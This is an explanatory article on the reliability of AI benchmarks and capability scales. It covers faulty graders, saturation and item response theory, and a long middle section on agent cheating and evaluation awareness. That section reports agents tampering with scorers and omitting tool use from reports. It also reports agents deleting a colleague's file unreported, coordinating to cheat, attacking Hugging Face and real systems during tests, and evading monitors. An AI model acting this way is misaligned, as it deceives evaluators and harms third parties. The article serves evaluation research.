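In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) looked for faults of this kind in well-known agent benchmarks. They studied 17, wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and applied it to ten of them: SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, MLE-bench, Cybench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld.

The checklist is based on two conditions. A benchmark has task validity if the agents that can complete a task are exactly those with the ability it is meant to test. It has outcome validity if the grader passes an agent exactly when the agent has completed the task.

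In part of τ-bench, the agent handles requests from an airline's customers. Some requests are impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should turn them down. For these, the grader checks that the bookings haven't changed. A program that does nothing therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. This is a failure of task validity, because a program can pass without the skill being tested. SWE-bench lacks outcome validity when a wrong patch passes its tests.

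Seven of the ten benchmarks had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. Some of the faults had large effects:

| Benchmark | What agents do | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Paid programming jobs | Agents aren't kept apart from the tests | An agent can score 100% without doing any job |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Customer service | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | 38 points too high |
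| KernelBench | Write code for graphics chips | The grader tries too few kinds of input | 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Use websites | The graders accept irrelevant extra text and some empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Use a web browser | Websites changed after the designers wrote the tasks | 28 points too low |

The OSWorld figure is probably an upper limit. The changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks, or 28%, so an agent could lose 28 points only if it would otherwise have passed all 13.

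A faulty grader also distorts comparisons between agents. If an agent really completes a share p of the tasks, and the grader passes a share a of its failures and rejects a share b of its successes, then

score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose a grader passes 20% of failed attempts and rejects 10% of successful ones. An agent that completes 10% of the tasks scores 27%, and one that completes 90% scores 83%, so a gap of 80 percentage points shrinks to 56. This assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates for every agent. An agent that looks for weaknesses in the grader gets more of its failed attempts passed, and may score higher than a more capable agent that doesn't.

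### Testing the grader first

Zhu and colleagues recommend finding such faults before using a benchmark to compare models. Designers can write an automatic solver to prove that each task is possible, and study any odd results in trial runs. With little effort, they can also test the benchmark on a program that does nothing, like the one that exposed the fault in τ-bench.

Zhu and colleagues tried the checklist on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. In trial runs, agents kept passing one type of task, which led the team to find a shortcut in the set-up. For another type, the grader had given credit for attacks that hadn't necessarily worked. They estimate that the repairs reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points.

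The solver takes the most work, because somebody has to complete every task first. That is demanding for a benchmark like FrontierCode, whose tasks each took over 40 hours to build, and impossible for problems that nobody has solved. The checks also find only the faults that somebody thinks to look for.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) deliberately adds loopholes to an existing set of programming and terminal tasks. A program can detect when an agent uses one, so nobody has to decide afterwards whether the agent cheated. Detection is reliable for the planted loopholes, but an agent may use others that the designers don't know about.

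### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists three kinds of behaviour that Gray Swan counts as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

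| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little. Chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table, though. The rates don't measure how much cheating inflates a model's scores on other benchmarks, since deleting a colleague's file, for example, may not fool any grader. Outsiders can't inspect the scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private to prevent contamination. The company pays for these tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

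The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked cheated without being prompted to. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system, and AISI counted a shortcut as cheating if it was outside the task's scope or against its rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI saw no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and suspects that training methods matter more.

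Cheating rates also depend on the tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs. Rates from different tests therefore aren't comparable.

### Reporting cheating separately

A pass rate alone doesn't show how many tasks a model solved without cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts, one for each combination. Under the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some models' pass rates were up to five times their rates of honest solutions.

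The lower number may understate the models' real ability, because a model that looked up an answer might have been able to work it out. Publishing both numbers gives a range. To narrow it, testers would have to close the loopholes and rerun the same tasks.

Telling the models not to cheat helped, but not enough to make the audit unnecessary. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still got at least one pass by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Kouremetis also notes that Anthropic published Opus 4.6's near-perfect results on Cybench without an audit for cheating. Saturation on such a test may partly reflect skill at finding published answers.

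Separate reporting also requires a definition of cheating, and some cases are unclear. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess" and gave it access to a computer with a chess engine. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, won 19, and did not mention the engine in its final report. Hoang then added a definition of a model's own ability as what it can work out through its own knowledge and reasoning. In five further games, Astra never used the engine and lost every game.

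Five games is a small sample, but the change is too large to be a coincidence. Someone could reasonably read "your ability" as including the available tools, especially when the developer trained the model to use tools. Astra also left the engine out of its reports, which is harder to excuse. Clearer rules would settle some of these cases, but designers can't anticipate every ambiguity, and a long list of prohibitions makes a task less like ordinary work.

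### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters most for tests of how a model behaves. Suppose a model breaks rules in 10% of real tasks and unrecognised tests, but in only 1% of the tests it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. If the next model breaks rules at the same underlying rates but recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to about 1.5%, and the developer may believe that the model has improved.

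Evaluation awareness could also undermine the argument that a low score shows a model is safe, because that argument assumes the model performed as well as it could.

According to MIRI, Anthropic found in March 2026 that Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking the BrowseComp benchmark and then found the answers online. BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure information on the web, so searching for the benchmark's answers looked much like doing the task.

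In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym used an unapproved message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had drawn some wrong conclusions about the scorer from the published paper on the benchmark. Agents can read the papers that designers publish to let other researchers check their methods.

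A model can also believe it is in a test when its actions have real consequences. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking evaluations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. The instructions had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access.

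One explanation is that Claude attacked real systems only because it believed the instructions. To test this, Anthropic edited the transcript of an incident to make clearer that the situation was not a simulation, left everything else unchanged, and had Claude Mythos 5 continue from there. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

This is good evidence that the belief was not the whole explanation, at least in that incident. It doesn't show how often models recognise tests or how much their behaviour changes when they do. Even with the edits, Mythos 5 may have considered a simulation more likely than not, and nobody can measure that confidence directly.

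*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October, after finding that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions. Using saved copies of websites protects outsiders and avoids OSWorld's problem of changing pages, but agents may more easily recognise the copies as a test.

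### Reading transcripts

Most of these findings came from transcripts, which record what an agent wrote and did at each step. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, to make sure cheating hasn't inflated the results. It says the extra work slows its evaluations down and that cheating can ruin them. Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, significantly affected METR's evaluation of it.

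Evaluators have too many transcripts to read themselves, so they use language models as monitors and have people check what the monitors flag. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's search for cases in which a model had reached the open internet. Reading 481 million transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 4,000 working years.

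*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) built programming tasks on which cheating was easy and compared several ways of detecting it. A model judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and extra hidden tests improved detection very little.

Rare behaviour is harder to count. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs involve cheating, and a monitor catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the honest runs. It will flag 90 cheating runs and 99 honest ones. People who review the flagged runs can discard the 99, but they won't see the ten cheating runs that the monitor missed. NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating in its review of agents' records, but it warns that its tool could have missed others. AISI likewise describes its rates as lower bounds.

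In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to cheating when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, though they may sometimes have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, but in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

No agent in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its records, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident listed. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that succeeded at either would be much less likely to appear in such a list. AISI expects its current methods to become less effective as models improve.

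### Tests built from real use

Designers can also make tests from incidents in ordinary use. A model should have more trouble recognising such a test, and the test measures a failure that people are known to encounter. Anthropic's edited transcript, which began with a real incident, is a small example.

Finding suitable test cases is laborious. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's checks while defeating its purpose. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about an agent that deleted a database than about one that did its job, so the collection is useful for deciding what to test but not for estimating how often agents misbehave. Developers have far better records of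 how people use their models, but those records contain private conversations and files. Removing the private details takes work and may leave gaps that let a model recognise a test.

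## Common scales that outlast single benchmarks

When a benchmark saturates, developers stop reporting scores on it, and the record of progress ends. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, after which AI companies stopped publishing their MMLU scores. A newer test can't continue the series, because percentages from different tests aren't comparable.

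### Item response theory

Schools have the same problem when students sit different exams, since 70% on a hard paper may show more ability than 85% on an easy one. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates the students' abilities and the exams' difficulties together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied it to AI models, and Epoch AI now publishes regular results as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The formula is

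expected score = σ( α (C − D) ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Chatbot Arena's ratings and METR's time horizons use the same curve, but here it compares a model with a whole benchmark.

A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, so the same rise takes about 35 points.

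Suppose three models have taken two tests, each with a slope of 0.1:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | not tested |
| Y | 88% | 12% |
| Z | not tested | 73% |

X scored 50% on the old test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, and both can be set at 100. By the formula, Y's 88% on the old test puts it 20 points above that test, at 120. Y's 12% on the new test puts it 20 points below that one, so the new test is at 140. Z's 73% on the new test puts it 10 points higher, at 150. Z is therefore 50 points ahead of X, although they never took the same test. Neither test alone could have measured that gap, because Z would score over 99% on the old one and X less than 2% on the new one.

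The comparison depends entirely on Y. If contamination had raised Y's score on the old test to 95%, the new test, Y and Z would all move up the scale by about 9 points, even though Z's answers hadn't changed. The real index has many models to link its benchmarks, but Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. The program also has to estimate the slopes, which takes more data than this example contains.

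The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, while the 2025 paper put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande and gave GPT-5 about 2.65. The scale has no maximum, so it can continue as long as somebody adds harder benchmarks. However, the newest benchmarks are difficult to place. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks, because few models had scored well on them.

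Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model's abilities. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which uses images, Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. A highly specialised model can be excellent in its own field and still get a low ECI.

### Evidence of acceleration

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best models' scores and found a rise of 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A later analysis by Epoch AI found that growth in the top ECI score sped up in April 2024, and was almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

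Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the later data. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. On the first three, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

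Epoch AI considers this strong evidence of acceleration on those three measures, but several other curves also predicted well, so it could not give a precise growth rate. WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each of its problems and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent training on working that way. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to reliably detect a change. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, so other abilities may not have improved as quickly.

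### An index that replaces its tests

The Intelligence Index, published by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, is a weighted average of nine evaluations. Knowledge work, coding, science and a general category each count for 25%. Readers can see the weights and disagree with them. FrontierCode 2.0, for example, counts for 15% of the total. Artificial Analysis aims to test every model under the same conditions, whereas the ECI combines Epoch AI's own results with other people's scores from different set-ups.

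Artificial Analysis keeps its index useful by replacing the benchmarks in it. In September 2026, it dropped GPQA Diamond because it was saturated and gave more weight to private test sets to make the index harder to game (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5, released in October, is the first built mostly on private datasets.

Scores from before and after these replacements aren't directly comparable. Suppose a model scores 95% on one test and 45% on another, for an average of 70. If a harder test replaces the first and the model scores 25% on it, the average falls to 35, although the model hasn't changed. The ECI would assign the harder test a higher difficulty, so the model's score would stay roughly the same. Sebastian Raschka's online gallery of language models keeps scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields. A model that has only an old score gets "N/A" for the new version.

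### Perplexity

Both indexes still need a supply of good benchmarks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a measure that doesn't involve questions. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text, expressed as a number of equally likely choices. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 before seeing them, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. Jelinek had used perplexity to show that a speech test was easy, while Pachocki proposed using it to compare models on the same text.

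Pachocki used the logarithm of perplexity, the loss that developers try to reduce in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

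Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

Pachocki suggested that AI companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

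Loss is attractive as a common scale because it needs no answer key and a model can't improve its score by pleasing a judge. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it, mainly because it doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, reproduces Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The last column is Anthropic's own capability index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, as it does on the ECI.

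| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model on Anthropic's index.

Kaplan also argued that loss is easy to game. A company facing a limit on loss would want a worse score, unlike developers on most benchmarks. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan warned that changes to the training method could raise the measured loss without weakening the model. Companies might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour.

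The figures for o3 and GPT-4.5 are strong evidence against using loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed using it with other measurements. Kaplan wants to add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the companies' trends but not the losses themselves. An independent evaluator could fix that by measuring every model's loss on the same secret text, but loss still wouldn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning.

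### Whether the intervals are equal

In August 2026 Gregory Lewis, then a contractor for the research group Forethought, argued that none of these measures can show *how much* better one model is than another. Each degree on a thermometer is the same increase in temperature, but nobody has shown that each ECI point, or each percentage point on a benchmark, is the same increase in capability.

The three models in the earlier example show why the ECI can't settle this. If we replace each capability C with a strength S = e^(0.1(C − 100)) and convert each test's difficulty to T with the same formula, the expected score becomes S/(S + T).

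| Model | Original scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 1 |
| Y | 120 | 7.4 |
| Z | 150 | 148 |

Both scales predict the same test results, but the step from Y to Z is 1.5 times as large as the step from X to Y on the original scale and 22 times as large on the new one. No benchmark score could show which is right, because the size of the steps depends on the choice of formula.

Time horizons have a real unit, but Lewis doubted that each additional minute represents the same amount of capability. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that upgrade would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggested that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, so steady progress by models would produce exponential growth in their horizons. Lewis also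 compared loss to human reaction time. Both are exact numbers related to intelligence, but someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as intelligent.

Lewis also questioned whether the 2024 acceleration was real. Benchmark designers began releasing many reasoning tests around when reasoning models appeared, and benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of earlier ones. METR's suite similarly moves from very short tasks to longer ones, which probably separate models more sharply. The ECI and the time horizon could therefore show the same bend because of how people built the tests. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, showed no bend. That fits this explanation, but it also fits Epoch AI's explanation about attempts and tools. Lewis did not consider the evidence conclusive.

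### What an ordering can support

Lewis's argument leaves many claims about progress untouched, because they need only a reliable ranking of models, sometimes with a calendar:

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| One model is more capable than another | An ordering |
| A company should pause before it exceeds a named model's level | An ordering |
| Open models are six months behind closed ones | An ordering and release dates |
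| Models will reach a given level by 2028 | A trend that continues |
| One new model was a bigger advance than the last | Equal intervals |
| Progress is twice as fast as it was | Equal intervals |

Kaplan's best objection to loss as a measure of capability still holds because it concerns the order in which loss ranks models. Loss ranks GPT-4.5 above o3, while Anthropic's index ranks it below, and stretching either scale wouldn't change that. Any limit on capability needs a measure that at least ranks models correctly.

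Dates can also show which of two companies progressed faster. If one company took twelve months to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's and another took six, the second was faster on any scale that ranks the models correctly. METR's finding that Anthropic had progressed 1.9 times as fast on a benchmark index since October 2025 as before depends more on the choice of scale, because it compares an earlier stretch of the scale with a later one. If the later points are easier to gain, that could explain some or all of the acceleration.

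Anyone can make progress look steady by labelling each level of capability with the date when a model first reached it. The best model then advances by exactly one year per year. This scale ranks models correctly and is useful for measuring how far one company trails another, but it can never show progress accelerating.

A forecast doesn't strictly need a scale with equal intervals, since a trend on a distorted scale can still continue. Forecasters can test how well a trend predicts later results as Epoch AI did, by hiding the later data and trying to predict it. But curves that fit the past about equally well can give very different dates for reaching the same level, and forecasters can't tell from past data whether a trend will continue.

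Claims of acceleration are safest when they specify the quantity that accelerated. OpenAI's loss fell about seven times as fast after February 2026, so its models were improving much faster at predicting that code, but this doesn't mean they were becoming more capable seven times as fast. For broader questions, Lewis preferred measures of things that people care about directly, such as unemployment, security incidents, or premiums for cyberattack insurance. These have causes other than AI, but a doubling of unemployment matters however one measures capability.

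## What the replacements have in common and where they differ

The table lists the main evaluations that failed and what replaced them.

| Evaluation | What failed | Who showed it | Replacement | New weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged demonstrations | Chosen examples flattered the system | ALPAC | Common task method | Everything depends on one agreed number |
| Loebner Prize | Shortcut: personas that excused bad answers | Shieber | Winograd schemas | Shortcuts nobody had foreseen |
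| Winograd schemas | Possible shortcuts | Sakaguchi and colleagues | WinoGrande | Filtered against one family of models |
| BLEU | Metric parted from human judgement | Callison-Burch and colleagues | MQM and COMET | MQM is slow, and developers can train on COMET |
| GLUE | Ceiling | Nangia and Bowman | SuperGLUE | Ceiling again |
| MMLU | Ceiling | Developers' own results | GPQA, then Humanity's Last Exam | Ceiling in the first, wrong answers in the second |
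| GSM8k | Contamination | Zhang and colleagues | GSM1k | New problems can leak too |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Ceiling | Epoch AI | Unsolved problems | Most models solve none |
| Chatbot Arena | Metric rewarded length and formatting | LMSYS | Style control | May penalise useful detail |
| SWE-bench Verified | Faulty grader, contamination | OpenAI | SWE-Bench Pro | Faulty grader again |
| Unit tests for patches | Metric parted from maintainers' judgement | METR | FrontierCode | Outsiders can't check the tasks |
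| METR's first task suites | Ceiling | METR | Harder tasks | Timing people is expensive |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Ceiling | Anthropic | Surveys, trials and audits | Slow, or dependent on company records |
| Agent benchmarks | Models cheated or recognised the test | AISI, Anthropic and others | Review of transcripts | Monitors miss cases |

Many replacements, including SuperGLUE and SWE-Bench Pro, changed the tasks and kept the rest of the evaluation. Harder tasks give scores room to rise for a while, but they don't fix faulty grading. Others changed the grading or the comparison, for example by having professionals count translation errors or by timing people on the same tasks. These changes dealt with deeper faults but cost far more.

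### How many benchmarks are saturated

These are well-known failures, so they can't show how common failure is. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks, mainly from AI companies' technical reports and highly cited papers. They distinguish saturation from stagnation. In stagnation, the top models are statistically tied but not near the ceiling, so a better kind of model may spread the scores out again.

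Their saturation index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the uncertainty in that gap:

SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = e^(−R²)

Here n is the number of test items. An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues classify an index of 0.7 or more as high and 0.9 or more as very high.

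Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, and the best and fifth-best models score 0.90 and 0.88. The square root of 400 is 20, so SE = √((0.090 + 0.1056)/20), or 0.099. R is 0.02/0.099, or 0.20, and the index is about 0.96.

The usual formula for sampling error would divide by 400 instead of 20, which would give an index of only 0.44. Akhtar and colleagues took the square root so that a few very large test sets wouldn't dominate the results, but this makes the index too high for large tests. With 40,000 items, the same two-point gap would be about nine times the usual standard error, too large to be due to chance, yet the index would still be 0.66.

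Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a high or very high index, 14 of them very high. The count depends heavily on the formula. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, though most moved only to a neighbouring one. Their ranking changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench, a set of regularly updated questions, had an index of 0.99 although the best models scored only about 79%, so some of the 29 may be stagnant rather than saturated. The index doesn't detect wrong reference answers either. Humanity's Last Exam had a low index of 0.22 even though auditors found errors in its answer key.

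Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, since a larger test lowers the index even if every score stays the same. But larger tests also detect smaller differences, as Bowman and Dahl had pointed out.

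Akhtar and colleagues found no reliable benefit from asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer than English ones, but they were also newer. Benchmarks written by experts did better than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

They also found no benefit from keeping the test set private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If privacy halved the chance of saturation from 50% to 25%, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, so the study could easily have missed a large effect. Besides, designers keep questions private mainly to prevent contamination, and a private test can do that and still be saturated if every model scores 98% without having seen the questions.

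Saturation is awkward for regulators, who need tests that stay the same for years. Akhtar and Reuel warn in slides about their study, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), that governments often can't update a fixed list of benchmarks as fast as the benchmarks become outdated. They consider saturation most harmful when a benchmark also has known validity problems, because people may wrongly conclude that models have mastered the ability it was meant to test.

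### Rankings last longer than scores

Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that benchmarks have been much better at ranking models than at measuring them. Models' scores change even between similar datasets, but the order of the models mostly stays the same. Hardt therefore calls rankings, not scores, "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

Some of the best evidence comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019). They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. Researchers had been tuning models on the old test images for almost a decade, so the models might have fitted those particular images. Recht and colleagues drew new images from the original sources. For ImageNet, they used Flickr photographs uploaded at about the same time as the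 old ones, and had online workers check them using the original instructions.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet results include:

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
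| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The newest models came from the most rounds of tuning but lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, which is evidence that tuning didn't cause the drop. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was about 1.7. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models scored almost exactly what they had on the original ImageNet test. The drop, which Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress, therefore depended on small details of how people selected the images. That is a good reason to distrust claims that a model has reached "human-level" accuracy.

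Hardt's other evidence supports the same conclusion. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that is as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

The order is less reliable at the top, though. PNASNet and NASNet swapped places and had the same rounded accuracy on the new images. When models' accuracies range from 44% to 72%, two rankings will agree closely even if the best few models change places. A few terrible systems made BLEU's correlations look impressive in the same way. A company choosing between the two best current models therefore depends on the least certain part of the ranking.

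### Why language models are harder to rank

The classifiers that Recht and colleagues compared on ImageNet were trained on the same labelled images, whereas language-model developers choose their own training text and rarely disclose it. A weaker model trained on more material like the test can therefore outrank a stronger one. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who prepared better for an exam, and recommends fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing it.

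That remedy has its own problems. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) notes that fine-tuning the same model on different reasoning datasets can produce very different scores, so the comparison depends partly on which dataset is used. Even a benchmark's official training set may not suit its test. MMLU's training set consists mainly of reading comprehension, while its test questions cover general knowledge. The paper proposes a form of reinforcement learning that needs no training set. Outsiders can use either method only on models they can train further.

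Hardt's second concern is that leaderboards now combine many tasks into one ranking. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tasks and loses on the third. If the leaderboard averages their ranks, A gets (1 + 1 + 2)/3, or 1.33, and B gets 1.67, so A leads. Two weak models then join. They come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, which pushes A down to fourth. A's average rises to 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks prevents this reversal, but it gives more influence to tasks on which scores vary widely, as the Winograd task did in GLUE.

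The third difficulty is that people are running out of ways to check the best models' answers, and model judges tend to favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct a judge's bias by comparing some of its verdicts with human ones. But according to Hardt, when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human verdicts would. In that case, a judge can make 500 expert verdicts at most as useful as 1,000.

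### Whether tests measure what their names claim

Two tests can also rank models alike without measuring what their designers intended. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the ability or behaviour each was supposed to measure. They dropped eight benchmarks because of saturation or formatting problems. Rankings on reasoning tests matched rankings on knowledge tests about as closely as they matched rankings on other reasoning tests. This supports Hardt's view that rankings carry over from one test to another, but it gives little reason to think the two kinds of test measure separate abilities.

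Different safety tests of the same property, such as bias or whether models refuse harmful requests, often produced model rankings that had little relation to each other. A developer could therefore make a model look better or worse on bias by choosing a different test.

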